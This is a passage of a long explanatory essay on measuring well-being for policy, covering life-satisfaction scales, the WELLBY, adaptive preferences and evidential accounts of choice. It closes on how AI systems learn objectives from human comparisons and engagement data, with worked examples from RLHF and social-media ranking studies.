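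Other researchers looked for evidence about the spacing itself. Kaiser and Andrew Oswald reported in 2022 that people who give low ratings to their job, marriage or neighbourhood are more likely to leave it later, and that the probability of leaving falls nearly linearly as the rating rises. Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer used the time people take to answer. Someone who is far above the threshold for "very happy" should say so faster than someone who barely reaches it, so response times contain information about differences between people who give the same answer. They rejected the usual statistical assumptions in some cases but found that the conventional conclusions held up fairly well overall.

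One could also compare medians, which do not depend on the spacing. The middle person in the first village answers "pretty happy" and the middle person in the second answers "not too happy", however we score those answers. But a median is not much use to an official who wants to know whether a large benefit to four people outweighs a small loss to six.

These replies make it unlikely that large and consistent findings, such as the misery of unemployment, result from the choice of scale. They give less support to small differences between groups with different spreads. They also depend on extra evidence about how people answer, just as economists who study choices must add assumptions about what the choices mean.

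### Life satisfaction in official appraisals

Governments have begun to use these numbers despite the difficulties. In 2021 the UK Treasury published guidance on well-being to supplement the Green Book, its manual for appraising policies. The guidance introduced a unit called the WELLBY, a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on the scale from 0 to 10, for one year. It recommended valuing each WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, within a range from £10,000 to £16,000.

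Suppose a council expects a new park to raise the satisfaction of 500 residents by 0.1 points for two years. That is 500 × 0.1 × 2 = 100 WELLBYs, worth £1.3 million at £13,000 each. If the park costs £1 million, its benefit exceeds its cost. The calculation treats a point as equally valuable regardless of who gains it or where on the scale they start. It would value a year of the clinic for Ann at £26,000 and a year of the bus route for Ben at £39,000, although Ann gains more.

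This has one clear advantage over willingness to pay: a one-point gain counts as much for a poor resident as for a rich one. But the Treasury still relied partly on choices to express a WELLBY in pounds. It used the value that the government already places on a year of healthy life, which derives from what people say they would pay for better health, along with estimates of how income affects life satisfaction.

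The Cornell and Denver results complicate the second method. Suppose people give money more weight when they choose than when they predict their happiness. Then an economist who calculates how much extra income would raise satisfaction as much as a quiet street does will tend to get a higher figure than one who asks what people would pay for quiet. The figures differ because people seem to want money for more than the happiness it brings. To decide which figure is right, we would have to decide whether those other reasons for wanting money concern people's well-being.

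### When a gap does show a mistake

Some of the evidence against using choices to measure welfare still counts if we add the premise that people failed to get something they wanted. In the cold-water experiment, the volunteers who chose to repeat the longer trial had nothing to gain from the extra pain, so it is reasonable to think that they wanted less of it and were mistaken. A smoker who wants to quit and can't also fails to get what they want. We can accept both examples without accepting hedonism.

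A person who cares about more than happiness can still make a mistake by forecasting her happiness badly. Suppose a woman is offered a demanding job that would give her a sense of purpose. She would give up at most 2 points of happiness for it. She expects to lose 1 point, takes the job and loses 3. She was right to care about purpose, but her choice was a mistake by her own standards, because she would have turned the job down if her forecast had been accurate.

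Benjamin and colleagues found that predicted happiness influences choices more than anything else they measured, and the German panel shows that people's forecasts of their satisfaction can be wrong in predictable ways. These results make it likely that people often choose things they would have rejected if they had known how those things would make them feel. This is a serious problem for economists who treat every choice as a reliable sign of what is good for the chooser.

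But a drop in happiness after a choice does not by itself show a mistake of this kind. If the woman had expected to lose 2 points and did, her reported happiness would fall even though she got the trade-off she wanted. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to know what she expected and what else she wanted from the job. Most studies that compare choices with later happiness did not collect this information.

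## Whether objectives can be chosen without saying what is good for people

A demanding job may change what a woman wants, so researchers who knew what she expected from the job, and what else she wanted from it, might still be unable to say whether she was right to take it. Governments, schools and employers change people's preferences all the time, often without meaning to. Under a formal theory, they should give people what they prefer, but if their actions change those preferences, they need to know which ones to follow.

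### When an action changes what people want

Suppose a woman has ten demanding wishes, such as finishing a history of her town, speaking Welsh with her grandmother and bringing up kind children. Six of them come true. A doctor offers her a painless treatment that would replace all ten with trivial wishes, such as having a biscuit with her tea, all of which would come true. The idea appalls her, but after the treatment she would be glad she had it and would consider her old ambitions a waste of effort.

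If we count the share of her wishes that come true, the treatment improves her life from 6 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. It goes against her present preferences but fits the ones she would have afterwards. All three standards use only facts about what she wants and what happens, so the claim that her good is whatever she prefers doesn't tell us which one to use.

Weighting the wishes by strength doesn't help, because the treatment might make her want the biscuit as badly as she now wants to finish the book. If every wish has a strength of 8 and we subtract the frustrated wishes from the satisfied ones, her present life scores 6 × 8 − 4 × 8 = 16 and the new one scores 80. Counting only global preferences, as Parfit did in the case of the addict, doesn't help either. The treatment changes the woman's preferences about her life as a whole, so we would still have to choose between the old ones and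 the new ones.

According to Voorhoeve, this problem arises when a person's *extended* preferences change. Her *limited* preferences are about her circumstances, with her tastes and values held fixed, while her extended preferences also cover which tastes and values to have. Suppose someone who cares only about pleasure plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant, but then comes to prefer steak. Only her limited preferences have changed. Before and after, she thinks the best dinner is the one she would enjoy most, so we can use that standard throughout. Voorhoeve thinks we can't avoid the problem by ignoring extended preferences, because they are part of any serious commitment. Someone who loves her partner, for example, wants to go on loving him and takes steps to make sure that she does.

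Voorhoeve's main example is Paul, a struggling artist who could go to business school, acquire a banker's values and succeed as a banker. Voorhoeve uses gambles to measure how far each life satisfies Paul's preferences. By Paul's present standards, the best life is being a successful artist who values art, which scores 1, and the worst is being a struggling artist with a banker's values, which scores 0. Paul is indifferent between his present life and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best life and a 20% chance of the worst, so his present life scores 0.8. He gives the life of a successful and contented banker only 0.3, but would give it 1 once he had a banker's values.

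If we judge each life by the preferences Paul has while living it, business school makes him better off, since 1 is more than 0.8. This implies that a grant to turn him into a banker would benefit him more than a grant to help him go on caring about art, though he would much rather have the second. If we judge both lives by his present preferences, business school makes him worse off, since 0.3 is less than 0.8. But then we must call the contented banker badly off by standards he has given up, and treat an offer to turn him back into an artist as a benefit. An average of the two has both problems. If Paul spends thirty years with an artist's values and then ten with a banker's, an average weighted by time implies that evening classes in art appreciation would do him good, even if he sees no value in them.

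Giving priority to present preferences would protect the woman from the treatment, but it would also count against a change in the opposite direction that someone would later welcome. Suppose another woman has ten trivial wishes, all of which come true. An education would replace them with ten demanding ones, of which six would come true. She finds books boring and does not want the education, but afterwards she would be very glad she had it.

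| Standard | Treatment (demanding wishes become trivial) | Education (trivial wishes become demanding) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wishes that come true | For | Against |
| Preferences before the change | Against | Against |
| Preferences after the change | For | For |
| Act only if both sets of preferences agree | No answer | No answer |
| What most people would probably say | Against | For |

None of the four standards gives the answers that most people would probably give. J. S. Mill proposed that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who know both. Here his test gives the same answers as preferences after the change, because only then has each woman lived both ways. Most people oppose the treatment and favour the education because they think writing a history and raising kind children are worth more than a biscuit. That is a judgement about what is good, and calling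 the biscuit "trivial" already presupposes it.

A desire theorist could accept the rule that both sets of preferences must agree, and the rule does settle some cases. A patient cured of migraines will usually approve of the cure both before and after it, however it changes her ambitions. But the rule gives no answer about Paul or either of the two women.

Officials could also refuse to alter anyone's preferences without consent. This sensible rule would stop the doctor from forcing the treatment on anyone, but it concerns what officials may do, not whether the treatment would be bad for the woman who refuses it. The rule is also sometimes impossible to follow. A school can't wait for a six-year-old to decide which ambitions she wants, because whatever it teaches will help form them, and a company whose AI system recommends videos to millions of people can hardly avoid influencing their tastes.

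Voorhoeve concludes that a public standard of welfare should be a list of goods that people with different values recognise as important. His list includes health, leisure and wealth, and broader goods such as developing one's abilities, living as one wants with family and friends, and succeeding in one's main projects. It would also include whatever helps people keep or develop the values they want to have. Critics of such lists object that using the same items and weights for everyone fails to respect each person's own view of her good. Voorhoeve replies that no preference-based measure fully respects that view either when people's values can change.

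This reply is fair, but it doesn't show that a list does better overall. If a man's values stay the same for decades, a preference measure can follow his own weights, unlike a common list. And since Voorhoeve proposes no weights for the items on his list, Paul could not use it to judge whether success as a banker is worth more than a struggling life in art.

### Preferences adapted to deprivation

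People also lose wishes without any treatment. In one of Aesop's fables, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) as a model of *adaptive preferences*, in which people stop wanting what they can't have, usually without noticing. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, a government could increase it either by giving people what they want or by withholding it until they stop wanting it.

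Amartya Sen made this a central objection to using poor people's desires or happiness to measure how well off they are. His examples include a contented beggar, a landless labourer and a housewife whose husband dominates her, all of whom may think their lives are going well because they have learned to expect little. He also cited a health survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. About 48% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were generally more deprived. The survey covered health rather than preferences, but its results suggest how much low expectations can distort people's judgements of their own condition.

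In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, the philosopher Nussbaum (2001) concludes that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She proposes a list of central human capabilities, things people should be able to do and be, and notes that many people throughout history have preferred not to grant some of them to women. One of her examples is Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. In Nussbaum's account, Vasanti seems to have thought the abuse was painful and bad, but part of women's lot. She later left and began helping other battered women report their cases to the police.

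Desire theorists have a good reply to this example. If Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, she presumably wanted it to stop. That desire went unsatisfied for years, so the theory implies that she was badly off. She stayed because of what she expected to lose by leaving, including, for a time, the chance of having children. A person can choose the least bad of her options and still prefer a good one that she doesn't have. The example therefore counts much more against economists who infer her well-being from her choice to stay than against the desire theory.

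Some people come to like conditions that others regard as bad. A desire theorist can say that satisfying such tastes is usually good for the people who have them. For example, a woman who has come to enjoy a secluded life may gain nothing from a job she doesn't want. This is plausible as a claim about what would benefit her now. But to ask whether her life is as good as the one she would have had with a different upbringing is to compare lives with different preferences, and the same problem arises for the theory as in Paul's case.

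The theorist could also count only informed desires. This works if the woman has adapted because of a mistake, such as believing that all husbands are violent, but less well if she knows the facts. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay opinion, asked people about a woman who endures domestic violence. They often thought that her attitudes had adapted to her situation, and tended to see those attitudes as rational, free and true to her identity. This suggests that excluding irrational or unfree preferences would still leave many of those that worry Nussbaum, at least if ordinary people decided which to exclude. Lay opinion can't establish how women in this position reason.

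If we instead excluded preferences that people formed only because they had few options, we would also exclude some sensible adaptations, such as that of a violinist with arthritis who takes up teaching and no longer longs to perform. Elster criticised only adaptation that happens without a person's awareness, and had no objection to people who deliberately reshape their desires to fit their circumstances. Yet a boy who gradually stops wanting to be a professional footballer may not notice the change, and nobody thinks he has suffered an injustice. Voorhoeve sets aside changes of preference that result from "unduly limiting circumstances". To decide which limits are undue, we need a view about which options people ought to have.

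The desire theory can explain most of what was wrong with Vasanti's marriage, but not what is missing from the life of a well-informed and reflective woman who has adapted so completely that she wants nothing she lacks. A defender of the theory has to say that nothing is missing, and someone who disagrees must say what is missing.

### Choices as evidence

Hausman and McPherson propose a way for economists to keep using preferences without accepting the desire theory. On their *evidential account*, preferences can be evidence of a person's well-being without constituting it, so economists would not need to decide what well-being is.

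In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch sets out Hausman's three conditions for treating a person's choice as evidence of what is good for her. She must have true beliefs about her options, judge competently what is good for her, and aim at her own good. Economists usually assume these conditions hold when they infer well-being from choices, but Hausman would trust a choice only where they do hold. Suppose a woman knowingly drinks arsenic because nothing else will convince the authorities that millions of people have it in their water. She meets the first two conditions but not the third, so her choice is not evidence that the drink was good for her.

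Two of the conditions mention what is good for the person, so economists need some idea of what that is before they can apply the conditions. Hausman accepts this, but says economists can rely on platitudes, such as "enjoyment contributes to well-being and illness diminishes it", which everybody knows without a philosophical theory.

Hersch replies on Hausman's behalf that officials who already know these things still need choices as evidence, because platitudes settle only the easy cases. They don't settle whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester, or whether the state should require people to have health insurance. Officials can use the easy cases to learn in what kinds of situations people choose well, and then trust choices in similar situations where no platitude applies. Similarly, an engineer might check a thermometer in melting ice and boiling water before using it at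 temperatures in between.

Sarch (2015) argues in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that the evidential account does not yet rescue welfare economics, because more work is needed to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of welfare. Nearly everyone who knows what arsenic does will refuse to drink it, but this is poor evidence that they choose well in harder cases, such as picking a pension or a career, where they have to forecast their feelings decades ahead. We can't measure how often they choose well in those cases without some independent way of telling which option was better.

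Hausman admits that the conditions, taken together, "are often not met" (quoted in Fumagalli). In a later article, *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare* (2022), he accepts that the findings of behavioural economics undermine the practice of letting individual preferences determine what makes people better off. The evidential account is therefore more modest than the theory it replaces, in that it lets economists use some choices but leaves them without a measure when the conditions fail.

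Hersch's own objection is that the account gives no special support to choices, even when the conditions hold, because platitudes can support other measures in the same way. It is a platitude that most people can tell roughly how well their lives are going, so answers to life satisfaction surveys are often evidence of well-being too. Platitudes also give us reason to distrust some answers, such as the contented beggar's and those in a 1983 experiment in which people reported much greater happiness with their lives after finding a dime on a photocopier. (In 2017 Stevie Yap and colleagues ran nine new tests of whether mood affects such answers, and found much weaker effects.) But if platitudes support both choices and surveys in a particular case, and the two favour different policies, Hausman's account provides no reason to follow one over the other.

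Hersch's examples of such conflicts are the Easterlin paradox and the patients who remembered a longer colonoscopy as the better one. Hausman can set the patients' preferences aside, because the platitude that more pain is worse if nothing is gained by it suggests that they judged badly. The Cornell students who would choose a practical career over a happier one are a better example than the patients, because they seem to have known what they were giving up. Their choices and their predicted happiness both look like good evidence, and no platitude settles how much happiness a practical career is worth.

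### Three requirements

Hersch, in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, generalises the objection. An account that lets officials promote well-being without taking a side between theories would have to do three things:

1. It must be an account of well-being as a whole, not just of some part of it or means to it.
2. It must give useful guidance about policy.
3. It must not rely on a substantive theory of well-being.

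He argues that nobody has yet met all three requirements. The philosopher Sam Wren-Lewis, for example, defended policies that promote psychological well-being by arguing that people need it to pursue whatever else they value. This avoids a theory of the good life, but it fails the first requirement because it treats psychological well-being as a means and leaves out the rest of a person's well-being. Hausman's account fails the second when measures conflict. If its defenders resolved the conflict by saying which measure was closer to what is really good for people, they would fail the third.

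Hersch examines accounts one at a time, so he can't prove that no account could succeed. But a more general argument supports his conclusion. When the main theories of well-being agree about a policy, an official can act without choosing between them. When they disagree, whatever she does goes against at least one of them, and she needs a reason for going against that one.

A policymaker might try to hedge by giving some weight to each theory of well-being. Suppose that a policy scores +3 on hedonism, −2 on the desire theory and −2 on an objective list, and that these scores are comparable. With equal weights the average is −⅓, so she should reject the policy. If she gives hedonism half the weight and the others a quarter each, the average is +0.5, so she should accept it. The decision depends on the weights, which express her view of how plausible each theory is.

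This argument still allows a good deal of guidance, because theories of well-being often agree. Nearly all of them imply that curing a painful disease is good for the patient. Hersch replies that in such cases any substantive theory would give the same answer, so we don't need a special account. That is true, but an official cares about having an answer, even if other theories would also have given it to her. Hersch himself treats guidance as a matter of degree: an account might pick out the single best policy or only rule out some bad ones. He grants that Hausman's account passes the most permissive test. His claim that nobody has met the three requirements together therefore depends on how much guidance is needed to meet the second.

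Whether officials can meet all three requirements also depends on what the third one forbids. Hausman's platitudes don't explain *why* enjoyment is good for people, so they leave open what Roger Crisp calls the explanatory question. But they at least partly answer the enumerative question, since "enjoyment contributes to well-being and illness diminishes it" puts enjoyment and freedom from illness on a list. If the third requirement forbids only explanations of why things are good, officials can meet all three wherever people agree about what belongs on the list and how much it matters. If it also forbids naming any goods, Hausman has already broken it. The second reading is the one that matters for anyone who hoped to choose an objective without saying what is good for people, because the formal theory was supposed to avoid even a short list.

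### Deferring to what people value

Hersch thinks the most promising attempt to meet all three requirements is *pragmatic subjectivism*, which the philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius defended in *Well-Being Policy: What Standard of Well-Being?* (2015). They want governments to promote well-being as the people affected by a policy understand it, whatever well-being really is. An official who privately agrees with Aristotle about the good life could adopt this approach in her work.

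Haybron and Tiberius object to imposing values partly because officials would run a substantial risk of choosing the wrong ones, even with expert advice. Hedonists, Aristotelians and others have argued for thousands of years without reaching a consensus, so it would be "needlessly contentious" for policymakers to commit themselves to one side. Haybron and Tiberius also object on moral grounds, because they think a policy meant to benefit people must be justifiable from those people's own point of view. A man told that the state has cut his hours for the sake of his friendships can reasonably ask who decided that his friendships mattered more than his pay.

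One approach relies on people's *personal welfare values*, which are attitudes about what matters in their own lives and are more robust than preferences, which can be fleeting. For example, a woman may scroll through her video feed for two hours every night and wish she did not. If she values sleep and time with her friends, and doesn't value the feed, then on this approach an official should go by those values rather than by her scrolling.

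Hersch objects that Haybron and Tiberius need to separate a person's values about her own welfare from her other values, such as her concern for the poor, but leave this for another occasion. Hersch also questions their claim that people's values about their own welfare tend not to be radically mistaken, arguing that Haybron and Tiberius would need a standard for what is really good for people to know this. If they instead said that people could never be mistaken, they would be subjectivists in theory as well as in practice.

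The second objection is strong against the claim about knowledge. Experts' disagreement about well-being is a reason to distrust them, but not a reason to think that everybody else is right. Haybron and Tiberius could point out that most people value health, enjoyment and freedom from suffering, and that all the main theories count these as good. But Hersch is right that this agreement gives no reason to trust people's values where the theories disagree.

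He gives less attention to the moral argument, which doesn't require people to be right about what is good for them. Like Thoma's suggestion that a government might defer to choices out of respect for autonomy, it may justify choosing an objective without saying what is good for people. But it relies on a different value judgement, about how officials ought to treat citizens.

The moral argument is also limited, because deferring to people's values gives an official clear guidance only if those values don't change. When a curriculum or a housing policy will change what people value, sometimes she can justify it only to the people they are now or only to the people they will become.

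### A compromise between theories

Hersch argues that officials can't avoid theories of well-being altogether, then looks for an account that takes from each theory only what its supporters care about most. He compares this to three friends choosing a sport to watch. One likes basketball because it has a ball, one likes tennis because the players don't touch each other, and one likes relay racing because it is a team sport. They can all watch volleyball, which has all three features.

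Hersch takes one requirement from each family of theories. From Woodard's classification he takes the requirements that only experiences count and that only satisfied desires count, though he loosens the second to cover whatever a person *endorses*, or approves of. Objective list theories are too varied to share a list, so from them he takes only the requirement that the good thing really happen. Together, these requirements imply that well-being consists of experiences that a person endorses and that are not illusions, or *endorsed veridical experiences*.

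| Case | Does she experience it? | Does she endorse it? | Is it real? | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evening with true friends | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An evening with people who secretly despise her | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The success of her children abroad, of which she never hears | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Piano lessons that she hates | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Hersch offers this account as a basis for policy, where he thinks rough agreement is enough, and doesn't claim that it is true. In an earlier article, *The Narrowed Domain of Disagreement for Well-Being Policy*, he argues that agreement is easier to reach in policy than in philosophy because policy concerns a narrower range of questions. For instance, a finance minister doesn't have to decide whether a dead novelist benefits when people start to read her books.

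Even so, proponents of the three families of theories may not find the compromise fair. The friends who watch volleyball each get the feature they enjoy, but a hedonist who accepts Hersch's account must agree that a lifetime of undetected illusion contains no well-being, though she thinks it could be the best possible life. An objective list theorist must accept that education does nothing in itself for a child who dislikes it. In return, she gets only the condition that good things be real, but nothing from her list. Hersch considered requiring that well-being consist of objectively good things, but rejected this as circular. He also considered requiring human excellence, but this would have excluded several important list theories.

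The account also resembles a desire theory more than a neutral compromise. Hersch says it is close to a view L. W. Sumner discussed, on which something benefits a person if she desires it, it occurs and she is aware of it. The account therefore has the same trouble as desire theories with changes in what people want. The woman who has taken the treatment has ten real experiences that she endorses, compared with six without it. To reject the treatment, an official would have to count some endorsed experiences as worth more than others, and the account includes no weights for doing so.

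No one yet has a way to measure endorsed veridical experiences either. Hersch suspects that the most promising measure is an index with one component for each requirement. But an index that adds up separate scores could give misleading results, because the account requires the *same* thing to meet all three requirements. A man might have delightful experiences that are all illusions and a real job that he dislikes, and still score well on feelings and on contact with reality.

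### Theories made for one purpose

Anna Alexandrova thinks philosophers should stop looking for a single account of well-being for all purposes. Daily Nous' *Philosophy of Well-Being* reports an interview in which she says the main theories are "pretty much unusable in practice", because they are too abstract and nobody has worked out how to connect them to measures. She defends *construct pluralism*, the view that different fields need different concepts of well-being, each fit for its purpose. She says it would be a shame if development economists defined well-being the same way as developmental psychologists.

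One purpose-built measure is a questionnaire that the European Foundation for Osteoporosis developed for patients with spinal fractures. A doctor choosing between treatments for these patients needs to know how each affects things like pain and mobility, but not whether well-being consists in pleasure or in satisfied desires. Its developers still had to decide what matters in these patients' lives, but that is much easier to agree on than what matters in every human life.

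The difficulty comes when someone has to choose between purposes. A reader of the interview asked Alexandrova what to do if one policy promotes well-being as development economists define it and another promotes it as developmental psychologists do. She replied that this new context needs a new, more general concept, which people would have to justify on political and practical grounds. Hersch raises the same point as an objection to her. A minister of health may manage with a concept of well-being made for patients, but a prime minister who divides a budget between health, education and defence has to compare their effects on people's lives as a whole.

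Her reply fairly describes what a prime minister must do but gives little help in doing it. Fumagalli (2022), in *A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being*, objects that approaches like Alexandrova's, which combine philosophical theories with empirical findings, don't say how to choose between rival combinations. Psychologists may settle on one and economists on another, and each may fit the evidence in its own field. Scientists learned to define and measure temperature by adjusting theory and evidence to each other in a similar way, but Fumagalli notes that calling something well-being also means saying that it is worth having. Alexandrova would accept this, since she has written that no choice of a concept of well-being is justified "without a theory underpinning it". Her proposal makes the value judgements smaller and easier to discuss, but it was not meant to remove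 them.

### How much guidance a formal theory gives

The arguments against formal theories support the claim that such theories guide officials only when someone adds value judgements to them. How much has to be added varies greatly from one decision to another. Critics sometimes write as if the theories gave no guidance at all, but the arguments don't support that stronger claim.

A school choosing between cotton and polyester uniforms could ask the pupils to wear each for a week and then let them and their parents vote. The school has to assume that comfort and cost matter to how well the children's lives go, and that pupils and parents can judge both after a week. Hardly anyone would dispute either assumption, and if both are true, the vote is good evidence of which uniform is better for the children. The school would probably choose worse if it relied on its head teacher's theory of the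 good life.

When officials consider making health insurance compulsory, they must decide how far to trust the choices of healthy young people who underestimate their chance of falling ill. That is partly a question of fact, but even with accurate forecasts, some people would rather spend the money now and take the risk. An official who overrules them for their own good has to claim that security is worth more to them than they think. Letting them go uninsured also requires a justification, either that they are the best judges of what security is worth to them or that the decision is theirs to make.

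Preferences give a school very little help in deciding whether to replace music with extra mathematics. The lessons will partly determine whether pupils grow up to care about music, and those who never learn to care may not miss it. Their parents' preferences are no more neutral, since the parents, like the school, are judging what would be good for someone else. The school can ask former pupils what they are glad to have learned, but pupils may well be glad of whichever course they took. The school therefore has to decide whether being able to enjoy music is good for a child, and how much mathematics a child should give up for it.

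## AI systems that learn their objectives from choices and ratings

Companies that build AI systems have mostly tried to avoid deciding what is good for people by letting a system learn its objective from them, either from their ratings of its answers or from what they click on and watch. This approach resembles a formal theory of well-being, because the designers choose a method for finding out what people prefer but leave the preferences up to them.

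### Training on comparisons

A language model is a program that predicts how a passage of text will continue. This doesn't make it a useful assistant, since the likeliest continuation of a question may be another question. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how researchers turned OpenAI's GPT-3 model into one that follows instructions. They worked in three steps:

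1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a sample of prompts (the requests that users type in), and the researchers trained the model to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons between pairs. The researchers used these comparisons to fit a *reward model*, a second program that gives any answer a score, *r*.
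3. The researchers then adjusted the first model by trial and error so that its answers scored higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they had at the end of the first step.

The second step needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one, called the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer *x* to answer *y* is

1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*))</sup>).

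If the two answers have the same score, the chance that a contractor chooses *x* is 50%. If *x* scores one point more, it is 73%, and if *x* scores three points more, it is 95%. The researchers look for the scores that make the contractors' actual choices most probable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but the method relies on the same kind of rule and data.

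The rule allows for mistakes and disagreement, which is useful because OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. It also gives the size of the difference between two answers, not just their order. But this size reflects how reliably people pick one answer over the other, which may have little to do with how much better it is for them. Suppose 95 out of 100 raters prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, but only 60 prefer an answer with the right dose of a medicine to one with the wrong dose, because most can't tell which is right. The fitted gap in scores is the logarithm of the odds, which is log(95 ÷ 5) ≈ 2.9 for the spelling and log(60 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.4 for the dose. A system trained on these scores would give the spelling about seven times as much weight as the dose.

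### What comparisons of answers leave out

Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the difference between any two of those scores, so the predicted chance that a person prefers one answer to another stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best way for the trained model to answer. The OpenAI researchers shifted the scores in this way so that the contractors' own answers had an average score of zero.

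Kőszegi and Rabin's problem with menus therefore applies here too, with each prompt as a menu of possible answers. A lonely man might ask an assistant to chat with him until he falls asleep, or to help him write to an old friend. Raters can compare the replies to each request. But their comparisons can't show which of the two conversations would leave him better off, because adding the same number to all the scores for one request wouldn't change how its replies compare.

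This does no harm as long as the system only answers the questions people bring to it. In OpenAI's 2022 training, each round had one randomly chosen prompt and one answer, so the model could not affect which prompt came next. The gap matters more for an assistant that can influence which conversations people have, for example by ending every reply with a tempting question. A developer could ask people to compare whole weeks with and without the assistant, which would require them to judge their lives over a longer period. The developer could also ask them to rate every conversation on a single scale, but this would depend, as happiness surveys do, on people using the scale in the same way.

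The people who compare the answers are also usually not the people who asked the questions. OpenAI's contractors had to guess what a user wanted from the prompt alone. They also followed instructions to put helpfulness to the user first during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The method is therefore less formal than it looks, because the company did not list what is good for people but did set standards for a good answer.

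Researchers often leave such choices unstated. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Most of the papers did not define "values" and relied on preferences instead. Smart and colleagues chose them from work published between 2016 and 2024 that cited four influential articles. Three of those articles were about training on human preferences, so the sample probably leans towards that approach.

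### Learning from what people watch

Social media companies can use data on what their users do, which is cheaper than paying raters. *Engagement ranking* orders posts or videos by how likely a user is to watch, share or reply to them. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask whether engagement ranking would serve users even if a company cared only about their welfare.

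Kleinberg and colleagues compare the company to the host of a party whose guest has just emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may hope somebody will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could safely refill it. They represent such a guest as two selves, an impulsive one that reaches for the next crisp and a reflective one that would like to stop at some point.

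In their model, a woman watches one video after another. While she is still interested, each video is worth *v* to her reflective self on average, and she gives up *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each video there is a probability *q* that she is still interested. Once she has lost interest, further videos are worth nothing to her. But there is also a probability *p* that a video appeals to her impulsive self, in which case she goes straight on to the next one whether or not she has had enough. If she uses the feed at all, her average net benefit from a session is

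(*v* − *W*) ÷ (1 − *q*) − *pW* ÷ (1 − *p*),

and the average number of videos she watches is

1 ÷ (1 − *q*) + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

In each formula, the first term covers the videos she wants to watch and the second covers those she watches after she has had enough. Suppose *v* is 2 and *W* is 1.

| The feed | *p* | *q* | Videos watched | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
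| Harder to stop watching | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Harder still | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| As hard as she will tolerate | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |

She watches eight videos in both the third row and the last, but benefits four times as much in the last. A company that records only the length of her sessions can't tell these cases apart. Suppose the company can change only how hard the feed is to stop watching, and keeps making it harder so that her sessions get longer. It will end up at the fourth row, where she gains nothing by visiting. If it goes any further, she will suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in such a case the feed that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero benefit.

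In the model, content that appeals to impulse can still be good for the user. Videos that are harder to stop watching may also be more enjoyable, and then some amount of this quality is best. Behaviour can also still be useful evidence. The reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, so a decision to delete it reveals more than an extra hour of scrolling.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. This seems right for the woman who scrolls every night and wishes she did not, but it requires judging which of her conflicting preferences to trust. Bernheim declined to make that judgement about the man who chooses salad on Monday and chips on Tuesday.

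### Engagement against stated preferences

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied how far Twitter's engagement ranking departs from what people say they want. They recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users saw all of these in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

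Users liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but among political tweets they liked the ranked ones less, by 0.18. The ranking also selected tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or their own side (by 0.24). After reading the ranked tweets, people felt worse about their opponents. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking.

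Engagement was a fair guide overall to what people said they wanted. It was misleading mainly about politics, and the average effect there was modest. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users as a whole, and people may understate to researchers how much angry content they want.

Milli and colleagues then picked out the ten tweets each user had most wanted to see. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Fewer of the tweets attacked the reader's own side, but about as many attacked the other side. A company that switched from engagement to stated preferences might therefore please its users more but also make them more one-sided. Whether it should switch depends on more than each user's well-being, as in the case of the shopkeeper who wanted his rival to go bankrupt.

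A newer study of the same site, since renamed X, suggests that the result depends on which behaviour a company counts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to detect the same values in posts. The accounts people followed tended to express the values they held (average rank correlation 0.30), but the values that the ranking promoted correlated slightly negatively with the users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

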